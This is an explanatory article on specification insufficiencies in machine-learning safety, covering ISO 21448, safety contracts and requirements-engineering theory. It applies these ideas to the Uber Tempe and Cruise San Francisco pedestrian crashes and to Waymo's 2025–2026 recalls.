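# Specification insufficiency in machine-learning safety: whether requirements on learned systems can be shown free of gaps

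## What a specification insufficiency is

A specification insufficiency is a missing, vague or wrong requirement that can contribute to harm even when a system does what its makers specified. The term is used in road-vehicle safety, where it applies to accidents in which no part broke and every program followed its instructions. It matters more as machine learning (ML) spreads, because engineers train ML components on examples instead of writing rules for their behaviour. The usual example is a camera-based pedestrian detector. Nobody can write down everything the detector must do, because nobody has a full definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera.

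A safety requirement specifies what a system or component must do, or must not do, for risk to stay acceptable. Engineers usually arrive at one by listing hazards, judging how likely and how bad each of them is, choosing safeguards, and writing down what each safeguard has to achieve. The finished system then goes through two checks. Verification, as the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines it, establishes that engineers built the system according to its specification. Validation establishes that the system is fit for its safety purpose. Verification can miss a specification insufficiency because test engineers derive their tests from the requirements. Anything missing from the requirements is then missing from the tests too, so a system can pass every test without the gap being detected.

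Training makes such gaps harder to see. In ordinary software, a programmer turns a specification into code and can trace each piece of code back to a requirement. For an ML component, engineers collect examples, label each with the right answer, and let an algorithm adjust the component's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels closely enough. The National Academies conclude that the data specify correct functioning, and that this implicit specification is always incomplete because no one can collect every camera image paired with every laser-scanner reading. For other inputs, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, that an input between two training examples should get a response between their labels. A component can also learn patterns nobody intended. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. It could still meet a requirement to tell the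 animals apart on a set of test pictures if the bears in those pictures also stood in snow.

Some of the incompleteness comes from the task itself. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) characterises autonomous systems partly by objectives that people can define only partially or implicitly. Someone who agrees to drive from York to London fills in the details on the way, but a machine doing the same drive depends on its developers for them. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) call the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification contains the "semantic gap". They trace it to environments and systems that are hard to predict, and to the transfer of decisions from a person who understands the context to a system that does not. The gap is a specification insufficiency only where it can contribute to harm,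 and much of it is harmless. For example, leaving open whether a mannequin in a shop window counts as a person may never hurt anyone.

### The distinction in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022), set the vocabulary for cars. An older series, ISO 26262, covers faults, meaning random hardware failures and systematic errors in hardware or software. Engineers who follow ISO 26262 assume the intended function is safe and guard against electronics that deviate from it. ISO 21448 addresses whether the intended function is itself safe. A car with no faults can still behave dangerously because it misperceives a scene, is too sensitive to small changes in sensor input, or makes decisions that differ from what people expect. ISO notes that these causes are particularly relevant to functions that use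 machine learning. ISO's catalogue lists the standard as due for revision, so the wording may change.

ISO's general term is "functional insufficiency", which covers insufficiencies of specification and of performance. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour when some circumstance on the road activates it. It can also leave the system unable to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, a foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while an assistance system needs supervision. ISO gives the example of adaptive cruise control whose following distance the developers specified incompletely, so that the car drives too close to the one ahead. In another example, the specification omits an uncommon road sign, so the system cannot process it. A performance insufficiency has the same consequences but comes from a limit on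 the technology, such as a sensor with too short a range, a processor that is too slow, or a weak actuator.

Either kind of gap can occur in the whole vehicle or in an element, such as a camera, a computer or a piece of software. The standard's scope statement mentions performance insufficiencies only for elements, but a note to the definitions allows them at vehicle level too. A manufacturer can specify the vehicle sensibly and then introduce a gap while dividing the work among components. ISO counts the requirements that engineers derive during this work as part of the specification, even if a company calls them something else. An insufficiency at vehicle level leads directly to hazardous behaviour once a circumstance activates it. At element level, the immediate result is a deficient output, which may do no harm until it coincides with a deficient output from another element.

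A triggering condition is the circumstance that activates an insufficiency. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a highway. The insufficiency is the system's poor accuracy, which existed before the mistake. The triggering condition is whatever about that sign, on that stretch of road, led to the mistake. A system can therefore drive for years without showing its insufficiency.

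Engineers limit what they have to consider by declaring an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as certain roads, speeds, times of day and weather. ISO remarks that "designed" here means "specified", which makes the domain part of the specification, so it can also be wrong. Narrowing the domain is a legitimate way to close a gap. A developer who excludes fog needs no requirement about pedestrians in fog, but the vehicle must then be able to detect fog. The National Academies point out that a detector for leaving the domain makes errors of its own when it relies on an ML component. They add that in open settings such as public roads, a system will encounter new kinds of objects even within its domain.

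An invented example shows the difference between the two kinds of insufficiency. Suppose a delivery van has a camera and a trained detector, whose only requirement is to report every adult standing in the van's lane within 15 metres. A child crouches in the lane to pick up a ball, the detector reports nothing, and the van hits the child. The detector met its requirement, but the requirement was too narrow. This is a specification insufficiency at element level, and the crouching child was the triggering condition. On another day, the detector misses an adult in a dark coat standing in front of a dark hedge. No part of the detector is broken, but it failed to meet its requirement, which is a performance insufficiency.

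The test that separates the two, here and in all the later cases, is whether a system that met every written requirement would still have caused the harm. It would have in the child's case but not in the adult's, because a detector that met its requirement would have reported the adult.

The question has to be asked about the component and the requirements that engineers gave it. If the van's specification also included the sentence "cause no harm", no system that met every sentence could have hit the child, and every conceivable gap would count on paper as a performance problem. A detector could meet the narrow requirement and happen to find crouching children too, but the gap remains because the requirement did not oblige it to find them. Where a requirement is vague, such as "detect pedestrians", people can disagree about whether it covers a crouching child. If a system built to one defensible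 reading would have hit the child, the vagueness is itself the insufficiency.

### The safety contract

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, puts requirements on ML components into a mathematical form that makes the gaps easier to locate. A complete list of the correct output for every input is out of reach in all but trivial applications, he argues, so the requirements have to be constraints that the outputs must satisfy. A safety contract pairs assumptions about the input with guarantees about the output:

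for every input i in I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

I is the set of all inputs, M is the ML system, and M(i) is its output for input i. A(i) is true if the input fits the assumptions about the operating domain and the rest of the vehicle. G(i, M(i)) is true if the output is good enough for that input. The arrow is logical implication, so the contract holds for any input where A(i) is false, no matter what the system does.

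For the invented van, let A(i) stand for "image i shows the lane in daylight" and G(i, M(i)) for "M reports every adult standing within 15 metres". This contract does not protect anyone at night, because A(i) is then false and the contract is satisfied whatever M reports. It also does not protect a crouching child in daylight, because G(i, M(i)) covers only standing adults.

No realistic detector meets its guarantee on every input, and no one could prove it if one did. Burton therefore gives a probabilistic version. Write p(i) for the probability of meeting input i in the operational design domain. Then

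(sum of p(i) over inputs where both A and G hold) ÷ (sum of p(i) over inputs where A holds) ≥ AC

Among the inputs that the system meets in use and that fit the assumptions, the guarantee must hold with a probability of at least AC. AC is the acceptance criterion, the lowest probability that is tolerable.

Whether the detector passes can depend heavily on p(i). In an invented example, AC is 0.999, and the van's detector keeps its guarantee on 99.99% of ordinary images but only 95% of images with a low sun in the lens. If low sun makes up 1% of what the van meets, the overall figure is 0.99 × 0.9999 + 0.01 × 0.95, or about 0.9994, and the detector passes. In winter the share of low sun might rise to 5%. The overall figure would then drop to about 0.9974, and the same detector would fail.

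Burton concedes that nobody can characterise p(i) perfectly for something as complex as automated driving. Engineers can instead measure a failure rate λ on a sample. They count the sampled inputs on which the assumptions hold but the guarantee fails, divide by the number on which the assumptions hold, and check that 1 − λ exceeds AC. This treats all sampled inputs as equally likely, so the estimate is only as good as the sample's resemblance to real driving conditions. *CUBICS* (2026) describes one way to avoid hiding the hard cases in a single average. Each ML component gets a separate contract for each situation, with degrees of belief in place of yes-or-no assumptions, and the separate guarantees feed into a global one. Under this scheme, low sun would have its own contract, but any situation that nobody listed would still lack one.

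Burton and Herd find that specification insufficiencies can enter at several parts of the contract. The model of the inputs and its assumptions may leave things out. For example, the people who described the van's route may never have thought of children at play. If so, the training and test data probably omit them too, because engineers use the description of the inputs to judge whether those data are representative.

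The guarantees may be too loose or too weak. Burton gives the example of "detect a pedestrian in the road", a requirement that looks complete but isn't. Someone still has to decide which characteristics define a pedestrian, from what distance the system must detect one, how much of the person may be hidden behind a parked car, and how many times in a row the system can miss a person before the vehicle does something unsafe.

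Engineers often cannot observe directly whether G holds, so they measure other properties instead, such as the share of pedestrians the detector finds, its robustness to sensor noise, or whether the detections it reports with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Burton and Herd state explicitly that the link between such properties and the guarantee is a hypothesis. To see how it can fail, suppose that the van's detector processes ten images a second and misses a standing adult in 10 images out of 1,000. If the misses are scattered, each lasts a tenth of a second, in which the van covers one metre at a speed of 10 metres per second. If all ten come in a row, the van drives 10 metres without detecting the adult. The miss rate is 1% in both cases, so both meet or both fail a requirement stated only as a miss rate.

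Setting the thresholds is also difficult, because someone must choose AC and people disagree about acceptable risk. ISO defines unreasonable risk by reference to "valid societal moral concepts", so the number has to be debated outside engineering.

Finally, assumptions become outdated when the environment changes, a company puts the system to a new use, or experience on the road reveals triggering conditions that the developers had not known about. A contract that was adequate at release can therefore become inadequate even if nobody changes the software or the text of the requirements.

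### Complete with respect to what

Requirements engineers faced the underlying problem long before machine learning reached cars. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997), separated three kinds of statement, and University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary, reproduces their definitions. A requirement expresses what the customer wants to be true of the world because of the machine. Domain knowledge describes the world as it is anyway, with or without the machine. A specification is also a wish, but one that engineers can implement directly. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, adds that a specification gives programmers enough to build the machine without knowing anything further about its environment. With K for the domain knowledge, S for the specification and R for the requirements, the condition that joins them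 is

K, S ⊢ R

This means R follows logically from K and S together. K and S must also be consistent with each other, because anything follows from a contradiction. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach this relationship to students as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula. Zave writes that the framework makes it possible to determine exactly what completing requirements engineering successfully means.

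The van can be made to satisfy the condition. Let R be the requirement that the van stops before it reaches anyone in its lane. S has three parts: the van never exceeds 10 metres per second, the detector reports any adult standing in the lane as soon as the van is 15 metres away from them, and full braking begins within half a second of that point. K also has three parts: full braking slows the van by at least 6 metres per second every second, anyone in the lane is already there when the van is 15 metres away, and anyone in the lane is a standing adult. The van travels at most 5 metres before full braking begins and at most 10² ÷ (2 × 6), or about 8.3 metres, while braking. The total of 13.3 metres is less than 15, so R follows.

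The derivation is valid, but the van is still dangerous because K is false in places. On wet leaves, full braking might achieve only 4 metres per second per second. The stopping distance becomes 5 + 12.5 = 17.5 metres, and a van that satisfies S hits the person. The crouching child falsifies a different assumption in K, that everybody in the lane is a standing adult. People seldom write such assumptions down. Writing out the whole derivation makes them explicit, so that somebody may object to them.

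Machine learning also makes it hard to write a specification in Jackson's sense. The detector's input consists of pixel values, and "adult" is not a property of any pixel. Burton and Herd call the pedestrian an emergent phenomenon from the standpoint of the image. "Report every standing adult" is therefore hardly a specification, because a programmer could not build the detector from it without knowing more about what adults look like. The training examples supply that knowledge implicitly. For ordinary software, K, S ⊢ R can be proved. When S includes a trained detector, showing that training produced the behaviour S describes requires a different kind of evidence.

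Even a perfect proof would show only that nothing is missing between S and R, given K. It would not show that K is true of the world or that R contains everything people care about. The van's R, for example, omits cyclists behind the van when it brakes hard, and no reasoning from K, S and R would reveal that omission. Requirements can be complete only relative to a stated reference, such as a list of hazards, a traffic law or a model of the environment. Engineers can check this relative completeness. For a road-sign reader, they can confirm that the requirements cover every sign in the national catalogue, but a hand-painted detour sign outside the catalogue would still be a gap in the requirements. Someone could then check the catalogue against another reference, such as a survey of real roads, but the survey would have its own omissions, so at some point people have to judge that a reference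 is good enough.

Safety engineers put that judgement in an assurance argument, where others can inspect it. An assurance argument is a structured, reviewable chain of claims and evidence that a system is acceptably safe, with its assumptions stated openly. Together with the evidence, it forms a safety case. The main claim ("the van is acceptably safe on this route") rests on narrower claims, which rest on narrower ones still, down to items such as test results, analyses and review records. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram so that a reviewer can point at a particular step and dispute it. Test results can support the claim that the van's detector finds standing adults, but the claim that standing adults are the right thing to look for needs different evidence, about who uses the route and how they behave there. Burton says an essential part of safety assurance is an argument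 that the requirements are free from significant specification insufficiencies, but he leaves that argument out of his paper's scope. Burton and Herd give it its own branch in their later argument structure.

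## Two pedestrian collisions: Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

The invented van had one detector with one requirement, but the software in a real automated car detects objects, classifies them, predicts where they will go and plans the car's movement, and each step depends on the one before it. Investigators have reconstructed two crashes in which several of these steps went wrong within seconds. In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. In 2023, a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a woman in San Francisco and dragged her. Neither investigation identified a hardware failure.

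The investigators describe what engineers designed each system to do more fully than they describe the written requirements behind the design. The test from the first section therefore has to change here, from whether a system that met its requirements would still have caused the harm to whether one that worked as designed would have. Designs are a reasonable substitute for requirements because ISO's notion of a specification is broad.

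### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo SUV was driving north on Mill Avenue at about 44 mph under the control of Uber's software. One operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the next few seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

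Uber's software combined readings from radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from a goal typical of its class and from its tracking history (its earlier positions). For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane was generally assigned the goal of travelling along that lane. The software assigned no goal to objects classed as "other" and treated them as stationary. It assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using that object's tracking history.

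In the last 5.6 seconds, the software changed the woman's class many times:

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and along the left lane |
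| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each change of class discarded the evidence that she was moving across the road, so the software usually went back to predicting that she would stay where she was. When a class lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane, the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles. At 1.5 seconds before impact, with part of her already in the car's lane, the software planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds, that plan no longer worked.

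The software now predicted a collision, but it did not brake. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision would require the car to decelerate at more than 7 m/s², or its deceleration to build up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. Uber told investigators that it added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, if the maximum permitted braking could not prevent the collision, the car would sound an alert and slow down gradually rather than brake hard to soften the impact. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman. The car was travelling at 39 mph when the operator grabbed the wheel, almost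 at the moment of impact.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the delay raised the impact speed, assuming the brakes respond instantly. About 22 metres remained when the emergency began. Braking at 7 m/s² over the whole distance would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph. But deceleration could build up at no more than 5 m/s³, so the car needed 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², longer than the time it had left. Within that limit, braking without the delay would have lowered the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph.

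### Applying the test to Uber's design

Misclassifying the woman looks like a performance insufficiency. Uber meant its software to recognise pedestrians, and if it had recognised her continuously, it might have predicted her crossing from her observed speed, even without a crosswalk. But NTSB investigators describe the software in two different ways. In one passage, they write that it never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design did not consider jaywalking. In another, they write that it could identify pedestrians but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking. If the classifier itself depended on crosswalks, the misclassification also came from a gap in the specification.

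Uber's design did not include the possibility that a pedestrian might intend to cross in the middle of a block, and this missing goal was a specification insufficiency. The rule about tracking history was another, although in that case Uber had written a bad specification rather than omitted one. The path predictor worked as its designers intended but produced the wrong path.

In terms of the safety contract, the path predictor assumed a stable class, and the classifier did not guarantee one. A perfect classifier would have made the history rule harmless, because the woman's class would never have changed, but a realistic requirement for a classifier tolerates some errors. A classifier could meet a hypothetical requirement for 99% correct labels and still erase a pedestrian's history just when the system needs it to avoid a collision.

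The braking rules fail the test most clearly. Uber had written rules for emergencies, and the car followed them. Uber could argue that the rules assumed an attentive operator, and the NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond.

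The operator's failure does not make the specification adequate, because ISO's definition covers foreseeable misuse, which includes inattention. The NTSB cites consistent research findings that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and says Uber did not adequately recognise the risk. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Its supervisors rarely reviewed video from the operator-facing cameras.

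### San Francisco, October 2023

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Cruise taxi with nobody inside was driving through a junction beside a human-driven Nissan. A woman was crossing on the far side against the pedestrian signal. She had passed the taxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan, which hit her at 21.7 mph and threw her into the taxi's path.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical root cause. It filed a redacted copy of Exponent's analysis with California's utilities regulator, together with a law firm's report on how the company had dealt with officials (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports into a single timeline.

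The taxi's software was tracking both the woman and the Nissan. It checked whether either would cross the taxi's path, but not whether they might collide with each other. The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. She landed in the taxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before the second impact. Exponent calculated that this was also the last moment at which a braking command could have prevented contact, so software that responded only to her arrival in the lane would have had to respond instantly to avoid hitting her. The taxi commanded braking 0.25 seconds before impact and hit her at 18.6 mph.

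A front wheel ran over her, and the taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again, dragged her roughly 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, and stopped for good 8.8 seconds after impact. The software ended the manoeuvre because the wheels were turning unevenly as the woman's body resisted the car's motion, not because it had recognised a person. Koopman writes that the taxi might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

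The taxi moved because Cruise had designed its cars to act after a collision. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), a collision detection subsystem determined the response. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was, depending on who else was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed.

The subsystem used an inaccurate track of the woman's position, partly because the body of the taxi largely hid her from its lidar. The subsystem registered a side collision, which called for a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop. The taxi was already in that lane and could have met this requirement by staying still. However, the software's map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software did not classify the position as a stopping place.

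### Missing requirement or wrong trigger

A requirement for behaviour after a collision therefore existed, but the software triggered the wrong part of it. In its recall report, Cruise treats staying still as the desired response to this collision. If the subsystem had identified the impact correctly, it would have ordered an emergency stop and the taxi would not have dragged anyone. By the test, misidentifying the impact as a side collision was a performance insufficiency. The wrong map label was an ordinary data error. A correct label would also have kept the taxi still, but only by coincidence, because the label had nothing to do with the woman.

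The specification nevertheless seems insufficient. Exponent found that Cruise's software chose its response to every object other than a vehicle as if the object were a pedestrian. The rules therefore apparently allowed a car to pull over after a side collision with a person, even though someone struck by the side of a car can also end up partly underneath it. Neither the recall report nor Exponent's conclusions mention a requirement to locate the person before the car moves.

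Koopman argues that the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be under the car, should be unambiguous before the car moves. He would also have had the taxi wait for Cruise's remote staff, who connected within five seconds of the impact, when the taxi was already pulling over. If Cruise's engineers set no such condition on movement, a car could follow its rules, register a side collision correctly and still drag someone. That would be a specification insufficiency, even though a wrong trigger is enough to explain this crash.

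It is unclear from the record whether they wrote one. Exponent's published analysis is heavily redacted. The recall form used by the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has a space for the cause of the defect, but in the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* that space contains only the letters "NR". It is also unclear whether Cruise required its software to recognise a person under the car. The woman's lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software detected them briefly but neither classified nor tracked them. If Cruise had such a requirement, this was a performance insufficiency; otherwise, the requirement was missing.

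The events before the taxi's impact are just as hard to classify. The software's failure to consider a collision between two other road users looks like an omission from the design. Exponent concluded that the taxi might have hit the woman even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision. That collision, however, happened about two seconds before the last moment for effective braking, which seems long enough for a computer to react. But Exponent allowed a human driver 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and more than a second to brake, so a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too. Exponent also acknowledged that a reasonable driver would not have driven on afterwards.

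Koopman also identifies a possible gap concerning traffic law. California requires drivers who approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk to reduce their speed. While the woman was crossing the taxi's lane, the taxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because an ML component predicted that she would leave the lane before the taxi reached her. She did, but the taxi was going faster as a result when she came back into the lane. Either Cruise's requirements omitted the duty to slow down, or they included it and the software did not comply.

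### Different gaps, different repairs

Uber's design left out a kind of road-user behaviour, while Cruise's covered the relevant phase of operation, the seconds after a collision, but apparently in too little detail. An engineer could find Uber's gap by listing what people do on roads and checking that the software has a response to each item. That list might not include a person trapped under a car, because being trapped is not a behaviour. To find Cruise's gap, the engineer would have to go through the phases of a journey and ask what could go wrong in each.

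Even a list that includes the right phase may not help much. In 2017, NHTSA published a policy with twelve safety elements for developers to address, including behaviour after a crash. Cruise had a function for that. A reviewer who checked only that every element had an entry would have found nothing missing.

Both systems also lost information about a person they had already detected. Uber's software discarded it by rule, and Cruise's stopped tracking the woman reliably about two seconds before the taxi hit her. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that when the taxi began to pull over, the software did not take into account that the taxi had just run over a presumed pedestrian. A requirement to keep acting on a recent detection of a person until something shows that the person is safe would have been relevant to both crashes.

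Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the Tempe crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two operators in the car. The revised software could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, and it kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. Uber also removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to lessen an unavoidable impact, and raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up from 5 to 20 m/s³.

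Uber also began leaving Volvo's own emergency braking switched on during automated driving. It had previously disabled it because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not give priority to one system's commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

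Uber re-ran the crash's sensor data with its September 2018 software. It reported that the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is good evidence that the software had improved but weak evidence about the gaps. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that the September version contained other changes. That version also recognised the woman so early that the old rule about discarding history might never have applied.

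Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October 2023, then recalled the collision detection software in 950 vehicles. NHTSA dates the recall filing to 7 November. Cruise said that with the updated software, the taxi would have remained stationary on 2 October. It described the remedy only as an update to the collision detection subsystem, so the recall report is evidence that Cruise corrected the trigger, but not that it added a condition for moving.

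By January 2024, Cruise's chief executive had resigned, and the company had dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Much of this followed from Cruise's failure to tell regulators plainly about the dragging, so these changes are weak evidence about the engineering.

### The hindsight objection

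After any accident, someone can write a requirement that would have prevented it. A critic could therefore say that anyone applying the test will always find a missing requirement, and that such gaps exist only in retrospect. Some Cruise staff took a similar view of the company's crash. Koopman, citing the law firm's report, recounts that they used the terms "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical" when they discussed whether the software could have tracked the woman through the Nissan's impact.

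Under the test, the false side collision was a performance insufficiency and the map label was a data error, so not every failure counts as a missing requirement. Where the test does indicate a gap, a fair assessment depends on what people knew before the crash.

Uber knew that its cars could meet jaywalking pedestrians. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and it trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course. The NTSB reports in one place that operators met such pedestrians "routinely" and in another that they did so "occasionally", but either would be enough to put jaywalkers on a list of hazards. Uber had in effect required its operators to allow for jaywalkers without requiring the same of its software. The accident statistics were less of a warning, since that stretch of road had no recorded pedestrian injuries in ten years.

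Whether the Cruise accident was foreseeable depends on how finely one describes it. Hardly anyone would have predicted that a Nissan would hit a pedestrian and that she would tumble over its roof and land in front of a driverless taxi. Almost any accident becomes unforeseeable if the description is detailed enough. But the dragging resulted from a much more general hazard, that a car hits someone and then moves before that person's location is known. An engineer could have identified this hazard by asking how pulling over after a collision might hurt somebody.

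Cruise later estimated that its software could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 cars each drove 50,000 miles a year, an assumed figure, such a collision would happen every eleven weeks at the higher rate and every two years at the lower. Cruise produced the estimate in about three weeks from past driving data and simulations. It could have used the same methods before the crash, although its analysts learned from the crash which circumstances to simulate.

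The objection is stronger when it concerns trade-offs, because a crash shows the harm that a rule allowed but not the harm that it prevented. Uber delayed braking because a car that brakes hard needlessly is dangerous too. Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in automated mode, 25 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the test car. Cruise had faced intense criticism for stranded taxis that blocked traffic, and Koopman suggests that this pressure may have encouraged a design that cleared the road quickly. Rules such as "always brake at once" or "never move after a collision" might close the gap that one crash exposed but open another. Uber reported no increase in false hard braking after it removed the delay, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so the result does not show what would have happened at the 45 mph it had allowed in Tempe.

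## Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026: floodwater, school buses and closed roads

Uber and Cruise each changed their software after one serious crash. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has made similar changes after incidents with no reported injuries, and US recall rules required it to describe them in writing. Between December 2025 and June 2026, it filed three recalls with NHTSA because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, into floodwater and into closed stretches of freeway.

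NHTSA does not approve automated driving software before it goes on the road. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the agency investigates afterwards, as a spokesperson explained in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). A manufacturer that decides to recall a product for a safety defect files a report giving the defect, the number of vehicles, the sequence of events and the remedy. Waymo owns all its cars and can send them new software, so they need not go back to a garage. Waymo left the cause blank in all three recall reports, so any diagnosis has to rest on its descriptions of the defect and the remedy.

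### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The flood swept it away (The Washington Times, 2026). Four days later, Waymo decided to recall the software in 3,791 vehicles. The published report gives its submission date as 6 May, but the Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* gives the filing date as 30 April, and a letter from NHTSA (2026) gives it as 1 May.

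The car slowed down, so its software had registered at least the possibility of deep water, but the car did not stop. According to Waymo's description of the defect, its cars may slow but not stop on higher-speed roads after detecting a flooded lane that is potentially impassable. If the requirement was to slow down for such a lane, a car that met it would still have driven into the flood. That would be a specification insufficiency, and earlier or more reliable detection would not have fixed it.

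Poor perception may also have contributed. A camera records only the surface of the water, so the software may have underestimated the depth. But the depth of water on a flooded road is normally uncertain, so the requirements have to specify what the car does when it cannot judge the depth. Always stopping has drawbacks too. In Austin in early May, a Waymo taxi stalled at water on the road while human drivers in the next lane passed through without difficulty, according to witnesses cited by Traffic Technology Today. A car that stops in a fast lane also risks being hit from behind. Waymo does not explain why the defect was confined to faster roads, but this risk may be part of the reason.

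On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars from driving at times and in places with an elevated risk of a flooded, higher-speed road. In terms of the safety contract, Waymo tightened the assumptions and left the guarantee unchanged. This was fast and did not require the cars to assess floodwater, but it made safety depend on Waymo's ability to predict where water would collect. The report mentions no interim change to the driving software, so a car that encountered a flood anywhere else would presumably have responded as before.

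Even with the limits in place, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Either the limits had failed to exclude fast roads that flooded, or the streets were slow ones and the recall had described the hazard too narrowly. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall report, and no later filing announcing one is known as of mid-November 2026.

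### School buses

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. Waymo did not have to discover this requirement, but in September 2025 an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo taxi driving around a stopped bus. NHTSA reports that the taxi first stopped, then steered around the front of the bus near students who were getting off, and continued down its left side past the stop arm. The agency opened an investigation on 17 October and considered other such incidents likely because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

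School districts were already counting the times Waymo's taxis illegally passed stopped school buses. Atlanta's district reported six between May and 11 November. Austin's had documented 19 in the school year by 24 November, when Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it had fixed the software. The Austin count reached 20 by 5 December and 24 by mid-January (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). In one Austin case, a taxi drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to a letter from the district's lawyer quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

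Waymo filed its recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December 2025. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the behaviour to a conflict between two functions. The software was supposed to wait for a stopped school bus, but also to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", which included public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting taxi was blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and it moved the taxi out of the way.

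Both rules are sensible, and a car can usually obey both. They conflict when the software predicts that the bus, or another priority vehicle, is trying to get past while the stop arm is out. Waymo says the features for priority vehicles existed before August without causing this behaviour. The insufficiency was therefore latent, and an update to a different part of the software exposed it. Uber's rule about discarding an object's history was similarly safe only while another component worked correctly.

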